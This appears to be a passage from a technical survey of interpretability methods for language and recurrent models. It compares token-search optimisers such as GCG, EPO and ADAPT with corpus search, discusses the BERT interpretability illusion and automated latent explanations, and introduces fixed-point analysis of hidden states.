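$\Delta a \approx \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{t,w}} - \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{t,v}} = (E_w - E_v)\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_t}$

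where $E_w$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $e_t$ is the vector at position $t$. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass provide this estimate for every token at every position.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly from one embedding to the other, and the two can be far apart. In the two-word example, it therefore predicts a gain of 1 from swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1), where the true gain is 0. Because that unit multiplies its two coordinates, the exact change is the estimate plus the product of the changes in the coordinates, or 1 + (−1) = 0.

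The third word from that example, at (−0.3, −0.3), shows the opposite error. Swapping it in is estimated to lower the activation by 0.3, but it raises the activation by 0.09. A program that tested only the swap with the best estimate would try the useless word and miss the better one, which it would find by testing the top two.

Practical methods therefore use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which interpretability researchers took over from work on adversarial prompts, repeats four steps:

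1. Run the model on the current text and compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot inputs.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, often several hundred of them.
3. Make a few dozen new texts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all the new texts and keep the one with the highest activation.

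A bad estimate therefore only wastes a run of the model. The search can still get stuck at a text that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG on its own usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a fluency penalty, so that the program maximises

$L_\lambda(s) = a(s) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log p(s_{i+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)$

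Here $s$ is a text of $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the previous tokens. The average of $-\log p$ is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on predictability.

The best value of $\lambda$ varies widely between targets. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) avoids choosing one by keeping a population of eight texts, each selected for a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. The texts trace a trade-off curve, from plausible text with a moderate activation to gibberish with a high one. At each iteration, the program makes 32 altered copies of each text, then picks the best of all 256 for each $\lambda$. A swap found while favouring fluency can therefore also improve the texts at the other end of the curve. Every 30 iterations, the program discards all but one text and rebuilds the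 population from it, which helps the search escape local optima.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on units inside Pythia-12B, starting from 12 random tokens. With 300 iterations, a run tests almost 77,000 texts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card. These are three of the texts from a run on a unit in layer 12:

| Text | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| HELSTON… but has not escaped entirely un | 85 | 4.95 |
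| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 642 | 6.00 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 5,928 | 6.75 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy. For 12-token passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data, a perplexity of about 40 is average and about 365 is two standard deviations above average. All three texts contain "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", so the unit probably responds to the beginning of a word like "unscathed". Thompson and colleagues don't interpret this unit, and one run is weak evidence, but the pattern remains in the third text, which is otherwise nonsense.

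They studied another unit, in layer 10, much more closely, with 60 runs from different random starts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The unit responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Only activations above about 5 reliably indicate such a phrase, because many unrelated texts produce lower ones. Someone whose only run stopped at 2.4 might well not have discovered what the unit responds to. In the image experiments of Erhan and colleagues, by contrast, most random starts led to about the same pattern, at least for small images.

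At a cross-entropy of about 4, the synthetic texts activated the unit more, by 1 to 1.5, than texts found by searching 500 million tokens from the Pile. Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase alone, which suggests that the unit adds up evidence from several phrases. Such combinations are rare in real text. For a unit in layer 3, EPO's texts again produced higher activations than the corpus texts, but the results were hard to interpret, and included words like "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items, and the word "depending".

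A broader test weakens the case for synthesis. Thompson and colleagues took 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for texts whose activations lay far along each direction. EPO found texts further along these directions than a search of 100 million tokens did when any text counted, but the corpus search did slightly better among texts with a cross-entropy below 6. Random directions need not correspond to anything the model uses, so the result may not hold for meaningful targets.

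Corpus search also takes less compute than EPO when there are many target units, because one pass over a corpus can record the best texts for thousands of units at once, while EPO needs a separate run for each. EPO takes less compute when there are only a handful of units.

### Latents as targets

Thompson and colleagues suggested trying the method on the latents of sparse autoencoders, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Other researchers did this with two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 1 2B, and obtained texts that *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes as moderately interpretable.

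*ContextBench* includes a larger test, on 205 latents from Gemma and Llama models. Graham and colleagues chose latents that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. For each latent, they scored each method by its highest activation among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO beat the strongest corpus example for 95 per cent of the latents. GPT-4o, given the corpus examples and a description of the latent, wrote a text that beat the strongest example for only 17 per cent.

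They also tried two ways to help EPO change several tokens at once. In one, GPT-4o periodically generates variations on the current texts. In the other, the program keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a few random ones, and a second model rewrites everything in between. The second method improved modestly on plain EPO, doing better on 60 per cent of the latents and worse on 37 per cent.

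Some results corrected existing descriptions. The corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO showed that famous people from the past activate it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading automatic description, and EPO's texts showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o had relied on the description and missed this. These corrections are a better argument for synthesis than higher activations, because they change what a researcher would expect the latent to do on ordinary text.

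The range for cross-entropy is permissive, though. Its upper limit of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the "WESTINGTON" text would pass if the scoring model gave it the same perplexity as Pythia did. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and people's ratings of fluency, but a text can be within their range and still be hard to read.

### Beam search and ADAPT

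Token search can also work without gradients. Beam search builds texts from left to right. At each step, it extends each text in a set with several tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, runs the model on the extended texts, and keeps those with the highest activations. The run that measures a text's activation also produces the predictions for its next token, so the method needs no backward pass.

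This approach can only add tokens at the end, where Cardoso and colleagues also measure the activation. They give the example of a latent that responds only to the token "foo". Each new token has to be another "foo" to keep the activation high, so the search produces "foo foo foo" and cannot go back to look for a better context before the word.

The ADAPT method starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of a text. It then improves the resulting texts by swapping one token at a time. About half of the rounds take new tokens from the gradient shortlist, and the rest take them from the language model's predictions. ADAPT keeps three groups of texts that do not compete early on, so that variations on one good text cannot crowd out everything else. The fluency penalty starts small and grows during the run.

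Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, using texts of about ten tokens. They compared the methods in pairs and counted how many latents each method activated more strongly than the other.

| Comparison | Latents on which the first method won |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
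| GCG against beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG and beam search tended to fail on different latents. GCG did better in early layers and beam search slightly better in late ones, which helps explain why combining them worked. A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics card.

GCG beats EPO here on 63 per cent of latents, but in Graham and colleagues' test EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent. The results differ mostly because the two teams scored the texts differently. Graham and colleagues ignored texts outside their cross-entropy range, which excluded most of GCG's texts. Cardoso and colleagues counted the raw activation, so EPO got no credit for producing fluent texts. They also gave GCG six independent starts, whereas EPO's six texts tend to become versions of one another. Neither result shows much about which method is better unless we first decide whether fluency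 matters.

### How far the gradient can be trusted

Cardoso and colleagues also checked whether the gradient estimate finds good swaps. For 50 latents, they took texts from earlier GCG runs and made 128 new swaps for each. They drew half at random from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates at a position, and half from the language model's predictions.

Among the shortlisted swaps, those that raised the activation were hardly more common near the top of the ranking than near the bottom, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient gave poor estimates for many of the successful swaps that the language model proposed, and the successful tokens that the gradient ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting. The estimate in the two-word example fails in the same way, ranking the only useful word last.

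The gradient is still of some use, however. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better gradient estimates were more often improvements. The gradient seems able to rule out much of the vocabulary but poor at ranking the rest, so a sensible way to use it is to make a long shortlist and choose from it at random.

GCG's results also depend on the starting text. In another test, on 50 mostly difficult latents, GCG did better in 62 per cent of cases when it started from text written by the language model rather than from random tokens. Even runs from the same text reached widely different activations, with a median spread equal to 20 per cent of the highest activation in the corpus.

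All these models are transformers, so recurrence cannot have caused the dead ends, the large differences between runs or the unreliable rankings.

### Whether fluent text explains more

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent texts are more likely to occur in use, reveal more about the underlying mechanism and point to patterns that generalise. Thompson and colleagues also want texts that people can understand. In image networks, penalising unnatural inputs produced pictures instead of coloured static, so it is natural to expect a similar benefit for text.

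Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty helps GCG. They reran GCG on the difficult latents with penalties of four strengths, and stronger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty did not help the search avoid dead ends. Three raters then judged texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1, for no visible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and nearly all the texts with higher activations than the best corpus example were easy to interpret. ADAPT's texts got clearly better ratings than those from either version of GCG.

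This is good evidence that gibberish can be informative, but the raters had an easier job than someone studying an unfamiliar latent. They saw the researchers' explanation of each latent and corpus examples, so they only had to judge whether they could recognise a known pattern in the text. One of the raters was also an author of the paper. ADAPT's success doesn't count against fluency, since ADAPT itself uses a fluency penalty and takes many of its tokens from the language model's predictions.

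Other research helps to explain why people can read some gibberish. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2025) examined unreadable optimised prompts for six language models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected what the model wrote next. Of the other tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the output, some were filler that other words could replace, and a few could be removed. Experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens. An unregularised image has no such readable parts because individual pixels mean nothing, whereas every token in a gibberish text is at least a piece of a word or a symbol.

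A text that people can read may still affect a model in an unusual way. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) optimised prompts to make a model continue as it would after a given ordinary sentence. The optimised prompts contained more rare tokens than the original sentences. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small number of the model's activations, although both led to similar output. In most layers, however, setting those activations to zero changed the output about as much for ordinary prompts as for optimised ones. The model thus represents the two kinds differently but does not obviously rely on a separate mechanism for gibberish. Both studies optimised prompts for a model's output, so they are only indirect evidence about texts that maximise a latent.

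The two sides are partly answering different questions. Cardoso and colleagues show that readers can often interpret text that isn't fluent. Graham and colleagues are more concerned with whether the text resembles what the model will process in use, which ratings of interpretability can't show. A researcher can address most of both concerns by looking at texts from the whole trade-off curve. If "escaped entirely un" appears in every text along the curve, the pattern doesn't depend on the gibberish around it.

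### Token search on recurrent models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used token search to maximise a hidden unit or latent in Mamba, RWKV or an LSTM language model, and the closest results have other targets.

The earliest example is *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their gradient estimate on a news classifier. A convolutional layer turns characters into word vectors, and a two-layer LSTM with 500 hidden units processes them. The classifier predicts the topic from the LSTM's last hidden state, so an early word can affect the prediction only through the state. Ebrahimi and colleagues could change the predicted topic by changing about 4 per cent of the characters on average. Gradient-guided swaps therefore work through an LSTM, at least for a class score. In both examples that open the paper, the altered word is among the last three in the sentence.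 A gradient that fades with distance would make such changes more likely, though two hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies Mamba, a current recurrent model. It uses a search without gradients to show that a few tokens can make a Mamba layer's state almost independent of the text before them.

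Without direct experiments, we can only estimate the compute needed from how these models work. For a short text that starts from a zero state, the search should take about as much compute as it does for a transformer of similar size. It takes more if the result has to hold in the middle of a document. Testing every candidate from 20 realistic starting states would increase EPO's 77,000 runs to about 1.5 million, and its running time from 200 seconds to more than an hour. A transformer needs just as many runs to test every candidate after 20 different preceding texts.

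The memory needed depends on the type of layer. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (Shirokikh and Nikolenko, 2026) notes that a recurrent layer can continue exactly from one saved state, because it needs nothing else from the past. A single state is therefore enough to continue from a document of any length. In a hybrid, the attention layers still need their cache.

Swaps inside a long text are more awkward. If the program changes a token in the middle of a 1,000-token text, everything before that token stays the same, and the program can skip it if it has the state from just before the change. A transformer's cache already allows a restart at any position. *PrefixChain* (2026), a paper on storing such states, reports that one saved state takes up about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MiB for Kimi K3, another hybrid model.

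 Saving a state after each of the 1,000 tokens would take about 73 GiB for the Qwen model.

A program can mostly avoid the memory problem by saving fewer states and recomputing the tokens in between. By Shirokikh and Nikolenko's formula for evenly spaced states, $M$ saved states in a text of $N$ tokens leave about $N/(2(M+1))$ tokens to recompute on average. Nine states would take 675 MiB and add about 50 tokens to each test. Each test already has to process the tokens after the swap, about 500 on average, so recomputing adds only about a tenth to the work.

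The quality of the gradient is a more serious concern. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that in a layer of Mamba or a similar model, the effect of a small change at step $s$ on the output at step $t$ shrinks at least exponentially with distance:

$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\left(e^{-\kappa(t-s)}\right)$

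The rate $\kappa$ depends on the largest factor by which the layer scales its old state, and is close to zero if that factor is close to 1. In the Mamba models measured, the gradient did fall off roughly exponentially, both before and during training. The proof assumes that the layer scales each entry of its state separately, so it doesn't directly cover Gated DeltaNet, whose erasing step mixes entries.

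How much this harms token search depends on how the program picks its swaps. The one-unit network from earlier, $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$, is a good test if its only "tokens" are +1 and −1. Suppose the network starts from a zero state and reads a text of twenty −1s.

| Swap to +1 | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| First token | about $10^{-45}$ | 1.95 |
| Last token | 0.003 | 0.035 |

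A program that ranks all swaps together, as *HotFlip* does, would swap the last token. GCG and EPO pick the position at random and use the gradient only to compare tokens at that position, so they would soon try swapping the first token, which has a large effect. Token search can therefore find an early token that matters even when gradient ascent on a continuous input would barely change it.

With a real vocabulary, the shortlist for an early position still has to contain a useful token. If the gradient there is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the shortlist is arbitrary. EPO may have trouble sooner, because it computes a single gradient for the activation and the fluency penalty combined. If the activation's contribution to that gradient has faded at early positions and the penalty's has not, the shortlist there will consist of tokens that make the text more fluent, regardless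 of their effect on the unit. ADAPT takes some candidates from the language model's predictions, which avoids relying on the gradient but doesn't direct the search towards the target.

A small gradient may also correctly reflect that early tokens matter less. Wang and colleagues trained several models to classify images fed in as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66 per cent. A transformer lost more from noise at the beginning. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) reports a similar bias for text. Information at the end of a prompt had the most influence in all three Mamba models it tested.

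If token search on Mamba produced a text with a random beginning and a meaningful ending, it would be hard to tell whether the unit ignores the beginning or the search failed there. One check, which needs no gradients, would be to replace the early tokens with many others and measure the unit's activation each time. Another would be to run the same search on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a recurrent model and a transformer of the same size trained on the same text.

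## Finding real text that activates a recurrent unit

Researchers who study units in LSTMs and GRUs have usually searched existing text instead of synthesising it. In a corpus search, a program runs a collection of texts through the network, records every unit's activation after every token, and lists the places where a chosen unit's activation was highest. Someone then looks for what those places have in common. This requires no gradient and no conversion between embeddings and words. If the program runs whole documents from the beginning, the text before each place produces the network's state there, so nobody has to choose a starting state.

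### Ranking contexts by activation

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, call their version of this procedure top-K contexts. They applied it to the two GRUs in Imaginet, the caption model that Poerner and colleagues later rebuilt:

1. Feed every sentence through the GRU, one word at a time, and store the hidden state after each word.
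2. Arrange the stored states in a matrix $M$ with a row for each unit and a column for each word in the corpus, so that $M_{it}$ is the activation of unit $i$ after word $t$.
3. Sort each row by activation and keep the $K$ highest entries, for example 20.
4. For each entry, print the word together with the two or four words before it.

| GRU | Some of one unit's top contexts | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
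| Visual | two teddy bears; three teddy bears; teddy bears posing | Teddy bears |
| Visual | with noodles corn; bowl with meat; salad has broccoli | Food |
| Language model | other cars driving; engine car traveling; with passengers driving | A vehicle, then a verb of travel |
| Language model | dog sticking his; is brushing her; child brushing their | Possessives |

Some units depend on earlier words. One unit in the language model has top contexts such as "around a dirt" and "on a grass". Its activation is high at the word after the article, so it seems to carry forward information about the preposition. Kádár and colleagues also plotted activations word by word, which reveals more than a ranked list. A unit in the visual GRU responds modestly to the first food in a caption and strongly to a later one. In one caption, its activation rises a little at "broccoli", falls over the next two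 words, and peaks at "potatoes". Someone who saw only the peak might conclude that the unit detects potatoes.

Ranking works less well for a unit that holds its value. If a unit stays high throughout a long quotation, neighbouring words from that quotation can fill the whole list. Many recurrent units also get very close to the limit of 1, and the order among thousands of activations near 0.999 means little. It helps to keep only one entry per passage and to include some lower-ranked examples.

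Storing every state is practical for a GRU with 1,024 units. But for a model like Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers hold about 47 million numbers, the states for a million tokens would take 94 terabytes at two bytes per number. A program can avoid this by keeping a running list of the places in the text that activate each unit most and discarding everything else.

### Units that track quotations and line length

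The best-known examples come from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), in which Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux kernel source code. They then coloured each character of a text by the tanh of one entry in the cell state, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

In some of these coloured texts the pattern is obvious. One unit tracks the length of the line, starting high and declining with every character until the next line break. Others are active inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if" in the code. Another grows stronger as the code is indented more deeply, that is, as more blocks enclose it.

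The quotation unit stayed on for about 230 characters in one example, although gradients reached back only 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first learn from shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. This behaviour would be hard to find with feature visualisation, because the synthetic text would have to be long and the gradient might barely reach the opening quotation mark. A corpus search can find it if the corpus contains a long quotation.

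Karpathy estimated informally, without stating a criterion, that only about 5 per cent of units had learned something interpretable. He also describes a unit in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia's source text that is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link. It turns on only after the second opening bracket. Colouring the text makes it visible that the same character has a different effect depending on the state.

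### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks a more abstract property, sentiment. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte.

They found the unit by training a simple classifier rather than by ranking contexts. They ran each labelled text through the model from a zero state and trained the classifier on the final cell states. One unit stood out when they inspected how much each contributed. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. In reviews coloured by the unit's value, the value rises and falls with the sentiment of the passage the model is reading.

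Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. The samples include "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at +1 and "A waste of time and money." with the unit at −1. The negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and the paper prints only a few samples for each setting. Still, the intervention shows that changing the unit changes what the model writes, whereas a ranked list of contexts shows only that the unit and the sentiment are correlated.

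The high accuracy also led Radford and colleagues to suggest that this one unit holds almost all the model's information about sentiment. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that the other units hold much of this information too. When they removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained it, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On SST, a set of short film reviews, it rose slightly. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these did better on SST than a classifier that used the sentiment unit alone.

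The two results are compatible. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the running LSTM, so they did not test whether the LSTM relies on it. They showed that many other units carry the same information. A corpus search could find any of those units and make it look like the place where the model stores sentiment.

Their other experiment concerns the choice of time step. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST text lowered accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent for a classifier that used all units in the final state. A classifier that used the average state over all steps still scored 89.13 per cent. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent. Ranking reviews by their final activations may therefore mostly show how the reviews end.

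### Searching for patterns of several units

If information is spread over many units, it makes sense to search for several at once. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool that starts from a passage instead of a unit. The user selects words $a$ to $b$ and a threshold $\ell$, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout:

$S = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } \ a \le t \le b\}$

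The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after the passage, which excludes units that are nearly always on. The tool then searches the corpus for other passages and ranks them by how many of the same units stay on throughout. Ties go to passages that switch on fewer additional units.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, of various lengths and with different first words. Selecting "has invited" produced verb phrases. In a follow-up analysis outside the tool, the sets of active units separated noun phrases from verb phrases across a labelled collection. This did not require any single unit to represent noun phrases. They report that they could rarely interpret single units in text and biological data, with exceptions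 for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were much easier to interpret in an LSTM trained on pop-song chords, where one would turn on at the start of a standard progression and off when the progression resolved.

RNNVis, a tool by Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, connects units with words. The researchers note that activation maximisation does not carry over to discrete input. Instead, they measure how much each unit changes when the network reads a word $w$, averaged over all $N_w$ places where the word occurs:

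$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,x_t=w}(h_t - h_{t-1})$

For an LSTM, the tool measures a word's effect on a unit by the change in the cell state. It describes each unit by the words with the largest average effects, positive or negative. It then groups units and words together, so a cluster of prepositions, for example, appears next to the units that respond to them. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" had similar effects across the units, while "for" had quite different effects.

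Measuring the change helps with units that hold their value. A quotation unit is high at every word in a quotation, but it changes mainly at the quotation marks. Averaging the changes can hide this. Suppose the text uses the same character to open and close a quotation, and the unit jumps from −0.9 to 0.9 at the first and back at the second. The average change for that character is 0, even though it is the only character that affects the unit. Ming and colleagues also show the spread of changes for each word, which would be very wide here, so a careful user would notice the problem.

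### Finding the token responsible

A ranked list or coloured text shows when a unit is high, but the cause may be many tokens earlier. Kádár and colleagues have a simple test for this. They delete one word from a sentence and measure how much the GRU's final state changes:

$\text{omission}(i,S) = 1 - \cos\left(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\right)$

Here $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. A score of 0 means the two final states point in the same direction. For a caption about pizza, "pizza" had the highest score in the visual GRU. When that word was removed, the image that best matched the GRU's prediction changed from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes.

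The score covers the whole state, but one could delete words in the same way and record a single unit's activation. If deleting a quotation mark 200 characters back turns the unit off, that mark was responsible. This works even when the gradient has vanished, because a deletion is a large change. But the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical, and if two words each suffice to keep a unit on, deleting either one has no effect.

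Edits can also separate features that tend to occur together. A unit that activates on "two teddy bears" and "three teddy bears" could be responding to the toys, the plural or the number. Running "two wooden chairs" and "a teddy bear" through the network would help to tell which. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies the same principle to sparse autoencoder latents. It compares which latents are active when only one property of a text changes, for example when the same Serbian text is written in Cyrillic and in Latin script.

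Editing text won't suggest a pattern that the corpus lacks and nobody has thought of. If a pattern occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a search of a million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A search of 100 million will almost certainly find it, but perhaps only about ten times. Synthesis has an advantage here. For example, the synthetic input for Poerner and colleagues' "race" unit combined horses and motorbikes.

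### One unit with several apparent meanings

The sentences that most activate a unit in one corpus can also suggest a convincing interpretation that another corpus contradicts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

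The researchers ran the experiment with four corpora. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random or contained the top sentences for a unit or direction.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Units | 80% |
| Random directions in BERT's activations | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Perhaps more worrying, the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for units, even though a random direction need not correspond to anything BERT uses. So a readable list is poor evidence that a unit is a natural part of the model to study. Anyone using top-K contexts on a GRU could test for this by making the same lists for random directions in its hidden state.

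Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences. If one sentence about a song lies far along some direction, other sentences about songs probably do too, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. Each corpus also covers a narrow part of language, and people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. However, they found some directions along which the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily in all four corpora, so not every direction is meaningless.

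BERT is a transformer, so recurrence did not cause the illusion. The experiment does not show how common the illusion is in LSTMs, but the same causes could easily be present there. The quotation and line-length units that Karpathy and colleagues found are less vulnerable than most, because one can check them at every character of a new text instead of judging them by a few top examples.

Searching a mixed corpus can help, but it is better to keep a separate list of top examples for each corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern means more when the top examples come from several parts of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, though it grants that the illusion could still occur. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, all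 ten activations from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would have hidden one of the patterns completely.

### Why natural text is still valuable

One argument for corpus search is that natural text keeps the model within the range of inputs it learned to handle. An optimiser can raise an activation by exploiting responses that never matter in normal use, as may have happened when Baeumel and colleagues optimised vectors for BERT. Corpus search avoids this problem because every activation it finds comes from text that somebody wrote. The argument is stronger for recurrent networks, because real text also produces a realistic hidden state. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs explain image units better than synthetic pictures do, which gives the argument some experimental support.

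The reply depends on the corpus resembling the training data. The model with the sentiment unit was trained only on product reviews, so a legal contract would be natural text but very different from its training data. Using real text avoids artefacts of the optimisation, but an incomplete sample can still mislead a researcher. In the BERT experiment, Quora questions, Wikipedia passages and novels each gave a misleading impression of unit 221.

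### Automated explanations and tests on new text

Reading each latent's top examples by hand is too slow for models with millions of latents, so researchers now use language models. One model reads the examples and writes a short description, and a second uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three ways to score these predictions. In simulation, the second model predicts the activation's strength on a scale from 0 to 10. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. According to the paper's full title, pipeline choices dominate the variance in these scores, so a score of 0.8 from one set-up may not be comparable with 0.8 from another.

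A description can be too broad and still fit the examples. *SAGE* (2025) therefore includes a harder test, in which a model writes new text from the description and the researchers check whether the latent responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases where existing descriptions fit the real examples but fail this test. Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, described one latent as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written from that description did not activate it. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The other latent supposedly responded to third-person singular verbs but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

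*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a latent from its direction in activation space, without using examples. But the training used filtered Neuronpedia explanations, so the method may inherit some mistakes from corpus search.

When new text fails to activate a latent, the problem could be the description or the latent itself. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) rule out the first possibility by not using a description. They collect 15 real examples for each latent, with ten tokens of context on either side, and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of those new texts that activate it.

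Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know which texts were which rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating texts. So the failures came from the latents, which respond to only part of what their examples suggest. For instance, a latent whose examples are all harmful requests may not respond to many other harmful requests.

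Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. These averages probably overstate the larger dictionaries' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents too rare to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines rare latents directly, by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same latents stay active. Common latents nearly always did, but rare ones were less reliable, and least reliable in the widest dictionary.

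Tian and colleagues tested only transformers, and their procedure would need a change to suit recurrent units. They excluded latents that usually stopped activating when the text around an example was cut to ten tokens on either side. The quotation unit that stayed on for 230 characters would probably be excluded too, because the shortened text would often omit the opening quotation mark. For units that carry information over long distances, the new texts would have to be much longer, or the network would have to start each one from a state saved while it was reading the original document.

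## Analysing the hidden state as a dynamical system

A corpus search can show that a unit stays on from an opening quotation mark to the closing one, but not how the network keeps it on. To study that, researchers have optimised the hidden state instead of the input. They look for hidden states that the network leaves almost unchanged, then examine what happens to nearby states. Hidden states are continuous even when the input is text, so gradient descent can change them in small steps.

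### Finding states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed the method for networks that change continuously in time. For a network that updates in steps, one holds the input constant, writes $F(h)$ for the state that follows $h$, and minimises

$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h\rVert^2$

The quantity $q$ is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. If $q$ reaches 0, the state is a fixed point, which the network would never leave if the input stayed the same. A slow point has a small $q$ above 0 and can hold information long enough to be useful. The program runs the search many times, usually starting from states the network reached on real data. Each evaluation of $q$ takes only one step of the network, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through a long sequence.

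Minimising $q$ can find both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in at least one. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable fixed points.

The next step is to approximate the network near a fixed point $h^*$ by a linear one. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from $h^*$ and the constant input is zero, then

$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$

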